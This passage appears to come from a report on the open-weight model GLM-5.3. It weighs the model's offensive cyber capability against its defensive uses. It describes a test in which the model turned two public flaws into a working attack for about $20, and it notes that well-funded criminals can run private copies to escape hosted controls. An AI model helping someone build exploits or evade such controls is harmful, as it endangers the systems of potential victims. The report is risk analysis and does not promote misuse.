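Z.ai made its main argument for the release in August. Baptista and Chen report that it wanted advanced defensive tools to be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams rather than controlled by a few closed developers. The Straits Times reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. Z.ai's argument about access is reasonable, and Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports it, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the safeguards were weak.

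### Cost, misuse and defensive use

The cost of computing keeps some people from running their own copy. Ahmed notes that GLM-5.3 needs a lot of computing power. Even GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 160 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home graphics card can hold.

Using a hosted copy is cheap by comparison. In one of Anthropic's tests, a researcher gave GLM-5.3 Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Criminals with little money may therefore depend on hosts that can still stop them, while well-funded ones can avoid such controls by buying or renting the machines.

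The reported evidence of danger comes from tests on isolated or simulated systems. Press accounts of Anthropic's and Irregular's work do not mention a real attack made with GLM-5.3. This is weak reassurance, because someone who runs a private copy leaves no record with its developer. A victim may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions but could not identify the models behind the intrusion into its systems until OpenAI came forward.

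Defensive use is easier to document because defenders usually want others to know about it. Besides its public ledger of findings, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). Anthropic researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown browser flaws and reported them to the browser's maintainer.

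These examples show that the model can help defenders, but not that it helps them more than attackers. Defenders publish their successes while criminals hide theirs, so the public record would probably look much the same whether misuse was rare or investigators had not recognised it.
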